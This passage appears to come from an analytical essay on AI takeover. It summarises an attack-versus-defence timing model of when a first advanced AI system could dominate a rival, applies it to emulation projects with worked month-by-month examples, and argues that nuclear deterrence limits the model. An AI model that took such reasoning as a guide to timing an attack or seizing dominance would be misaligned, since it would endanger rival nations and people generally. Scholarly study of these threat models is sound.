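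The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the same problem as a race between attack and defence. They assume two advanced AI systems, the first of which attacks as soon as it can. It ends up dominant if

AT < LT + DT,

where AT is the time it needs to prepare and carry out an attack, LT is how far the other system lags behind, and DT is the time the other needs to prepare a defence. The length of the takeoff drops out because both systems have to go through it. In one example, the lag lasts months while attack and defence take days, and the first system has at least a 92% chance of dominating. Those inputs are hypothetical.

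If an emulation project has a six-month lead and its rival then needs three months to prepare a defence, any attack that takes less than nine months would succeed. If the rival stole a working emulation after one month and could use it immediately, the leader would have only four months. Growth matters here if it shortens the time an attack takes. If emulated planners could prepare one in a few weeks, even a leader whose files had already been stolen might succeed.

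The model assumes, however, that the second project has no defence until its own system is advanced enough to prepare one. Several countries already have nuclear weapons, some of them on submarines that are very hard to find. To defeat such a country, an emulation project would need to disable those weapons before the country could launch them. Its emulations might design a better submarine detector in a week, but people or machines would still have to build thousands of detectors and place them in the sea.
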